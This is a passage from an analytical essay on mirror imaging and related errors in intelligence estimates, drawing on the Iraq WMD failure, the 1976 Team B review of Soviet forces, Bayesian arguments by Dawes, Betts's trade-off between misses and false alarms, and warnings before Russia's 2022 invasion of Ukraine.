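Analysts also treated Iraqi deception as a fact rather than a hypothesis to test. In one CIA memo, they took inspectors' years of fruitless searches as a sign that the biological production units were "well hidden". When overhead photographs seemed to contradict a crucial part of Curveball's story, analysts set the photographs aside as a product of Iraqi deception. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN about an intercepted order to remove references to nerve agents. According to the Arms Control Association's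 *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon study of Iraqi records concluded that the order was part of an attempt to comply with the inspectors.

This habit grew out of the agencies' discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, that they had badly underestimated Iraq's programmes, partly because Iraq had hidden so much. They resolved not to be fooled again, and so became likely to make the opposite mistake, which Jervis calls overlearning. This mistake owes little to mirror imaging, because the analysts were reasoning from Saddam's own record. *Misreading Intentions* supports Jervis here, arguing that Iraq's long history of deception kept analysts from properly examining the possibility that Iraq had changed, and that most of what it was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate.

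It is also unclear how much thought analysts gave to Saddam's point of view. Weapons specialists did most of the work on the NIE, and regional analysts had a smaller part. A review for the CIA led by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director, found that the judgments rested almost entirely on technical analysis, old information and untested assumptions. Porter, a journalist, quotes Thomas Fingar, who once headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, as saying that nonproliferation specialists had become inclined to infer malign intentions, while regional analysts came to a wider mix of views. That inclination is closer to assuming the worst of an adversary than to assuming that he thinks like the analyst.

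Jervis concludes that careful analysts would still have said Iraq probably had active programmes and perhaps a small stockpile, while stressing how little direct evidence they had. He compares their evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit but not a criminal trial. His conclusion is reasonable for October 2002, though he may understate the contrary evidence. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run much of the weapons effort, defected in 1995 and told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material. Jervis admits that he cannot explain why the agencies paid so little attention to this. An analyst who took Kamel seriously would at least have had to write down the hypothesis that Saddam had disarmed.

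### Why Iraq looked guilty

Judging what analysts got wrong about Saddam's thinking requires knowing what he actually wanted and feared. The Survey Group's final report, which its leader Charles Duelfer delivered in 2004, found that Saddam mainly wanted to end the UN sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons later. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam had bluffed because he feared Iran and thought it too dangerous to show clearly that the weapons were gone.

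On this account, Saddam was trying to deter Iran, a goal the analysts had recognised, by a means they had not considered. Even Jervis, who largely accepts that Saddam was bluffing, finds the bluff hard to understand, because the threat of chemical weapons could not stop an American invasion and Iran was not eager for a fight.

The evidence for a deliberate bluff is thin. Much of it came from detained officials, who often played down their own part in events. *Misreading Intentions* found no sign of a concerted effort to maintain the illusion for Iraq's neighbours, only a general wish to project power. David Kay, who led the Survey Group before Duelfer, also had doubts. When Coll interviewed him in Baghdad in October 2003, Kay was exploring the theory but thought Saddam had not seemed especially afraid of Iran (Coll 2024, *The Achilles Trap*). When a minister worried that Iran might acquire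 such weapons, Saddam reportedly answered that the Americans and the Israelis would destroy them.

The CIA's review describes Iraq's behavior as less deliberate. The inspections of 1991 shocked Iraqi leaders, who had expected them to end within weeks. Saddam ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret, and Iraqi officials also destroyed the records that could have proved it. When Kamel defected four years later, the regime feared that he would reveal the documents it was still hiding, so it planted them at his chicken farm, blamed him and handed them over. The CIA came to regard this as a genuine attempt to come clean. But inspectors took it as proof of how much Iraq had concealed and became more intrusive, which convinced Iraqi leaders that no disclosure would end the sanctions.

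In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) bases an explanation on the choice facing a government that has cheated and must decide how much to reveal. If continued denial keeps sanctions in place and fresh admissions also make their removal unlikely, the government has no obviously good option. She adds a principal-agent problem, which arises when subordinates have interests or information that their leader does not share. According to the Belfer Center's notice for one of her seminars, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, Iraqi officials acted as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. In later work based on Iraqi records, Braut-Hegghammer describes disagreements inside the Iraqi state over what to disclose and what to deny.

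If she is right, some of the conduct that analysts attributed to Saddam was not his policy. In that case, the analysts made the mistake Allison criticised of treating a government as a single mind, and understanding Saddam better would only partly have corrected it.

Coll worked from several hundred transcripts, recordings and sets of documents from Saddam's government, some of which he obtained by suing the Pentagon. He thinks Saddam assumed after 1991 that the CIA knew Iraq had no WMD. Saddam therefore saw American accusations as propaganda in a long conspiracy to remove him, and the inspectors as spies. He had grounds for suspicion, since three American presidents had ordered the CIA to overthrow him. He expected his enemy to be ruthless but could not imagine that it would be so badly mistaken. Jervis found the same pattern in Washington's view of its adversaries.

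Coll attributes some of the errors in the long conflict to "mirroring", his word for mirror imaging, and his evidence suggests a fairly specific form of it. American analysts knew they were unsure what weapons Iraq had, but apparently did not consider that Saddam might think they knew. If he believed that Washington already knew the truth, obstructing the inspectors would have revealed nothing new, and cooperating with them would not have saved him. His conduct then looks much less irrational, though it still reflected a disastrous misreading of the United States.

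### Political pressure

Many critics think misreading Saddam had little to do with the failure, because the agencies were telling the White House what it wanted to hear. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, used declassified documents to argue that the agencies gave way to the White House earlier in 2002 than people had realised. A draft of the public white paper on Iraq's weapons existed in July, before anyone requested the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). Paul Pillar, formerly the agencies' senior analyst for the Middle East, charged in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006) that the Bush administration had politicised intelligence and picked unrepresentative reports to make its case. The published white paper also omitted many of the NIE's qualifications and dissents, as the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*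 reported.

The official inquiries rejected the charge that pressure had changed the analysis. The WMD Commission told the president that the analysts "were simply wrong". Wirtz found no evidence of politicisation either, and Jervis, who had at first suspected it, came to agree. Jervis points out that on other questions the agencies resisted strong pressure to link Saddam to al-Qaeda and warned that the aftermath of an invasion would be difficult, so they could reach conclusions the White House did not want. Analysts already held many of their beliefs about Iraq's weapons under President Clinton, and the flawed work on the aluminium tubes began in the spring of 2001, before there was significant pressure. The military also took real precautions against chemical attack, which suggests that officials believed the estimate.

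These comparisons show that the belief could arise without pressure, but they are less convincing about how firmly analysts held it. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) distinguishes the assessments before 2002 from the more alarming ones that followed, and describes the pressure on analysts as unusually intense. Jervis attributes most of that change to new reports, especially Curveball's, though he accepts that the political atmosphere encouraged excessive certainty.

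Critics also cite Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's MI6, who returned from Washington in July 2002 convinced that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Jervis answers that Dearlove meant Iraq's alleged link with al-Qaeda, since British intelligence agreed with the Americans about WMD. That is possible, but Dearlove had just described a plan to justify war by citing terrorism and WMD together.

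The Canadian case, which Jervis did not have for comparison, weakens his claim that the available evidence led everyone to the same conclusion. Barnes thinks the most notable difference between Canadian analysts and others was that nobody put significant pressure on the Canadians to slant their work. This does not show that pressure caused the American error, because services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had the weapons, and they were presumably under no pressure to justify the war.

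Jervis himself says the best evidence for politicisation is that the agencies did not reassess their estimate after UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002. The inspectors found nothing at a site that was supposed to be central to the biological programme, and they saw the disputed aluminium tubes in use as rocket parts. Some analysts may have thought the inspectors were looking in the wrong places, and the inspectors did lack the time to follow up every lead. Jervis suspects that once analysts saw that war was coming, they stopped looking closely at the evidence.

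## What goes wrong when an adversary is assumed to be alien or irrational?

An analyst who accepts that a foreign leader does not think like an American still has to predict what the leader will do, and the warning against mirror imaging does not help with that. Ideally, analysts would replace the discarded assumption with knowledge of the leader, but those who know too little tend to fall back on a stereotype or the worst case. Assuming the worst also seems safe. Raymond Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that Cold War estimators leaned towards it because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more defence than necessary.

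### Team B

The best-known attempt to remove mirror imaging from intelligence estimates was in 1976. Several hard-line members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the NIEs on Soviet nuclear forces were complacent, and George Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to let outsiders examine the same data. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel, which became known as Team B. Its organisers deliberately chose people who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, and gave them twelve weeks. Sherman Kent was among the experts who briefed them.

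Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), called mirror imaging perhaps the gravest cause of American misunderstanding of Soviet aims. Satellites and listening devices produced plenty of evidence about Soviet missiles but very little about why Moscow wanted them. Team B thought the estimators had filled this gap with their own outlook, mostly without noticing. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimators assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack and, once they had them, would prefer to spend money on consumers. The estimators also discounted Soviet talk of a worldwide socialist victory, much as they would an American campaign speech.

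Team B's account of how mirror imaging arises is plausible. But the team went on to describe how Soviet leaders thought, drawing on Russia's history of expansion, military writings, party statements and the scale of the arms programmes. It concluded that they were committed to global hegemony and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

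Little evidence could have counted against this picture. Team B granted that Soviet leaders had backed down whenever a military confrontation with the United States threatened, but attributed this to weakness that would soon pass. It treated missing evidence in a similar way. The agencies thought the Soviet navy had little chance of learning to track American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B found this too categorical, given how much Moscow was spending on the research. It said the absence of new detection systems was hard to understand, and suggested this could mean that the Soviet Union had already deployed some.

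Probability theory limits this kind of reasoning. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* a possible finding, then

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) P(not *E*).

The probability of a hypothesis, P(*H*), is a weighted average of its probability if a piece of evidence is found and its probability if it isn't, so those two cannot both be higher than P(*H*). If finding a detection system would have made Team B's view more likely, not finding one had to make it at least slightly less likely. Team B overlooked this, and CIA analysts made the same mistake about the inspectors' fruitless searches in Iraq.

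Garthoff compared several of Team B's judgments with what happened later.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-20 medium-range missiles | Moscow could quickly convert them to intercontinental range | It converted none |
| New ways of detecting submarines | Possibly in use already | The threat did not arise |
| Economic limits on strategic forces | None so far, and unlikely in the foreseeable future | Moscow had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |

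Ten years after Team B warned of possible Soviet military challenges to the West, Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for radical disarmament. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the NIEs were wrong. He had worked on estimates at the CIA and then on the arms control talks that Team B's backers opposed, so he was not a neutral judge. His verdict is too sweeping, because his own figures support part of Team B's case. In 1964 the agencies did not expect Moscow to try to match the American force, and they predicted 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, when there were actually 1,371 launchers. The estimates for the next few years were also too low.

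In a draft review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (CIA, 1977), the staff who oversaw the intelligence agencies' joint work agreed with Team B that estimators had wrongly expected Moscow to settle for rough parity. Soviet planners had toyed with assured destruction, the ability to devastate an attacker in return, under Khrushchev, but had dropped the idea in the mid-1960s. Analysts would have been readier to expect Moscow to seek superiority if they had seen its missile forces as an outgrowth of Soviet artillery. On submarine detection, however, the staff found that analysts had openly discussed how the United States and the Soviet Union differed, and had disagreed with Team B because of their analysis. The staff also called Team B's own picture of Soviet aims "asserted, not documented". The Senate Intelligence Committee, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*,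 also accepted some of the criticisms but objected that Team B represented only one segment of opinion.

Team B was also right that the agencies had underestimated Soviet military spending. A source who had seen the 1970 budget reported a figure twice the American estimate. Team B took this as proof that the armed forces had priority for resources. That may have been true in 1970, but a burden twice as heavy as estimated was also a reason to expect that Soviet leaders would eventually want to limit it.

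The panel still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with exposing mirror imaging and other pitfalls, some of which it says still distort American assessments. That defence could be correct even if Team B was wrong about Moscow, since estimators could have projected American ideas onto Soviet leaders even if those leaders did not expect to win a nuclear war. Garthoff admits that nobody can fully settle what the leaders believed, but he knows of no evidence that they ever thought they could win.

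He also notes that the estimators of the 1960s thought a few hundred protected missiles would be enough for deterrence, yet the United States, which also wanted mainly to deter, had decided to build more than a thousand. More mirror imaging might have helped in this case, because an analyst who asked what Americans had done, rather than what American theory required, would have made a better forecast.

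### Overcorrection

American forecasts of Soviet missiles swung between high and low. In December 1957, shortly after the launch of Sputnik, the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. It had four. After satellite photographs showed that this "missile gap" did not exist, the agencies produced the low forecasts that Team B later attacked. Then they overestimated again. In every year from 1978 to 1985, the Soviet Union deployed fewer warheads than even the lowest figure in their projected range.

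This looks like overcorrection, which means trying so hard to avoid a past error that one makes the opposite one. Garthoff thinks it may partly explain why the agencies underestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the early 1970s and overestimated it from 1977 to 1980. But he also mentions new evidence from missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978, which had gone better than expected, and he denies that Team B's arguments had much influence. A swing from one error to its opposite is therefore weak evidence of overcorrection by itself. The case for overcorrection is stronger with Iraq, because the agencies had resolved after 1991 not to be fooled again.

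The later overestimates led the agencies to expect by 1978 that a Soviet first strike could threaten America's land-based Minuteman missiles by 1980 or 1981, and politicians began to speak of a "window of vulnerability". In the mid-1980s the agencies changed the estimated date to the early 1990s.

### When one's own reaction is evidence

If throwing out one's own perspective can make a forecast worse, it must sometimes contain information. The psychologist Robyn Dawes explained why in 1989. Let *p* be the share of a population that would make a certain choice, and suppose that nothing is known about it, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The expected share is then 1/2. Now a member of the population notices that she would make the choice herself. This is more likely to happen when *p* is high, so by Bayes' rule the probability density of *p* changes from 1 to 2*p*. The new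 expected share is

∫₀¹ *p* × 2*p* d*p* = 2/3.

An analyst who predicts an adversary's choices from her own is using herself as a sample of one, which is better than no sample. Dawes showed that people's tendency to think that others share their choices, which psychologists had long regarded as a bias, is partly sound statistical reasoning.

The calculation holds only if the analyst and the people she is predicting can be treated as draws from the same population, which is what someone who accuses her of mirror imaging disputes. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that they can. The probability that the adversary makes the same choice is 2/3 if Washington and the adversary belong to one population and 1/2 if they are unrelated, so overall it is 7/12, or about 58%. If she becomes certain that they are unrelated, it falls only to 50%. To conclude that the adversary will probably do the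 *opposite* of what she would do, she needs evidence about the adversary. Team B needed such evidence for its conclusions and could not get it by showing that the estimators had projected American views.

An analyst's own reaction also matters less as other evidence accumulates. Suppose she knows how ten comparable governments acted, and only two of them made the choice. The same method gives an expected share of 25% before she counts her own reaction and 31% after. Mirror imaging does the most damage when an analyst lets her own reaction, which is a single case, outweigh a good record of how the other side behaves.

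In 1987, Stephen Hoch asked people to predict others' attitudes and compared their predictions with the actual answers. He found that projecting their own attitudes often made people more accurate, and that many would have done better to project more. But his participants were predicting people in their own society, so his result is a poor guide to how well an American official could predict the Politburo.

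The usual advice to analysts is to take the other side's perspective. "Perspective Mistaking" (2018), by Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether this works. The researchers told some participants to take another person's perspective, then tested all of them on tasks such as reading emotions from faces, spotting lies and predicting a spouse's preferences. Most people asked beforehand expected the instruction to help. It made participants less self-centred but no more accurate, and if anything slightly less accurate, because the views they substituted for their own were no better. In the last experiment, talking to the other person did improve accuracy.

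These were short tasks, and an analyst who has studied a country for twenty years has far more to draw on when imagining its leader's position. But the result closely matches the problem with Team B, which also removed one bias without finding a reliable substitute. It is also consistent with Kent's complaint about the mock Kremlin staff, since imagining how someone thinks adds no new facts about them.

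### Betts's trade-off

Richard Betts, a political scientist who has written widely on surprise attack, identifies a drawback of encouraging analysts to expect the unusual. As Jervis summarises his argument, analysts' ordinary assumptions are usually right, and they fail when a leader behaves extraordinarily. More imaginative analysts may get the extraordinary cases right, but they will misread many ordinary ones.

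An invented example shows how much harm this can do. Of 100 foreign leaders, 90 behave ordinarily and 10 oddly. An analyst who always expects ordinary behaviour is right 90 times. A more imaginative colleague spots 6 of the 10 odd leaders but also wrongly expects odd behaviour from 18 of the 90 ordinary ones, so she is right only 78 times. She has 6 fewer misses but 18 more false alarms, so her method is better only if a miss does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm.

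The threshold depends heavily on how rare odd leaders are. If only 2 in 100 were odd, and the colleague made errors at the same rates, a miss would have to be more than sixteen times as harmful as a false alarm. A surprise nuclear attack might well be that much worse, which is why worst-case reasoning appealed to Cold War estimators. But they tended to assume that false alarms did little harm. Garthoff objects that they hardly ever considered how American reactions to an exaggerated threat might lead Moscow to build more weapons, in which case a false alarm could help create the danger it warned of.

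Whether behaviour seems ordinary or odd also depends a good deal on what the analyst knows, though the example makes these look like fixed categories. In October 1973 Anwar Sadat's Egypt attacked Israel, which was militarily stronger. According to Jervis, Sadat wanted to convince Israel that it could not keep things as they were, and to draw in the United States as a broker, neither of which required a great victory. Jervis thinks an outsider could have worked this out, though with difficulty, whereas Saddam Hussein's view of the world in 2002 was outside the normal range. Analysts who had grasped Sadat's aim could have expected the attack without expecting more strange behaviour from everyone else. Better information about a particular leader can thus reduce misses without adding false alarms, unlike a general suspicion of foreigners.

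### Ukraine, 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is the best recent argument for taking mirror imaging seriously. French military intelligence had followed the Russian build-up closely but doubted that Moscow would launch a full invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, said afterwards that his services thought conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the attack began. Volodymyr Zelensky and his closest advisers also doubted that Putin would do something so self-defeating, and Ukrainian commanders expected the main fighting to be in the east.

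American and British intelligence did warn of an invasion, and they relied on much more than a darker view of Putin. By October 2021, according to American officials, they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained extraordinary detail about its plans. Other evidence also suggested an invasion. Some Russian units stayed in Belarus after an exercise instead of going home, ammunition accumulated, and blood supplies moved towards the border. Estonia's foreign intelligence service wrote that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February and lacked only a political decision.

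The American government also sent people to find out what Moscow was thinking. Dara Massicot (2023) recounts that about three months before the invasion, the CIA's director, William Burns, and the American ambassador, John Sullivan, met Nikolai Patrushev, a hawkish adviser to Putin. They told him they knew of the plans and that the West would respond severely. Patrushev said nothing about an invasion, but Burns took his manner to mean that the Russian army could achieve what it wanted. Burns and Sullivan told President Biden that Moscow had decided to invade.

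That account may make their judgment sound firmer than the official view was at the time. In December Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was still saying that Putin had not decided. Biden first said he was convinced Putin would attack in the last week before the invasion. The captured plans therefore showed that an invasion was a serious option, but someone still had to judge whether Putin would choose it.

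Washington shared much of its intelligence with allies, but many of them still doubted that Russia would invade. They may not have seen the most sensitive reports, and the false American claims about Iraq had made some of them wary. But French officers knew about the Russian troops and still thought an invasion unlikely because a war would be so damaging. Kahl later said that the Americans and British had been "a little more courageous" in their assessments. Most likely, American and British analysts were persuaded mainly by the Russian plans, and their readiness to believe that Putin would take the risk kept them from explaining the plans away.

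False alarms also harm some governments more than others. Officials in Washington suggested dates in January and February that passed without an attack, which caused them some embarrassment. In Ukraine, Zelensky complained in January that talk of invasion was causing panic in the markets. Betts's trade-off implies that Zelensky had some reason to demand stronger evidence than Biden did, though failing to foresee an attack would also harm Ukraine far more than the United States.

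The French were right about the cost. By August 2023 American officials put Russian casualties at about 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But the French wrongly assumed that Putin foresaw this, when he apparently expected a quick victory. Given that belief and his wish to control Ukraine, the invasion made sense, as Khrushchev's missiles did, and analysts did not have to think him irrational to foresee it. American analysts may have found his belief easier to recognize because they partly shared it. They also overrated the Russian army and underrated Ukraine's ability to resist.
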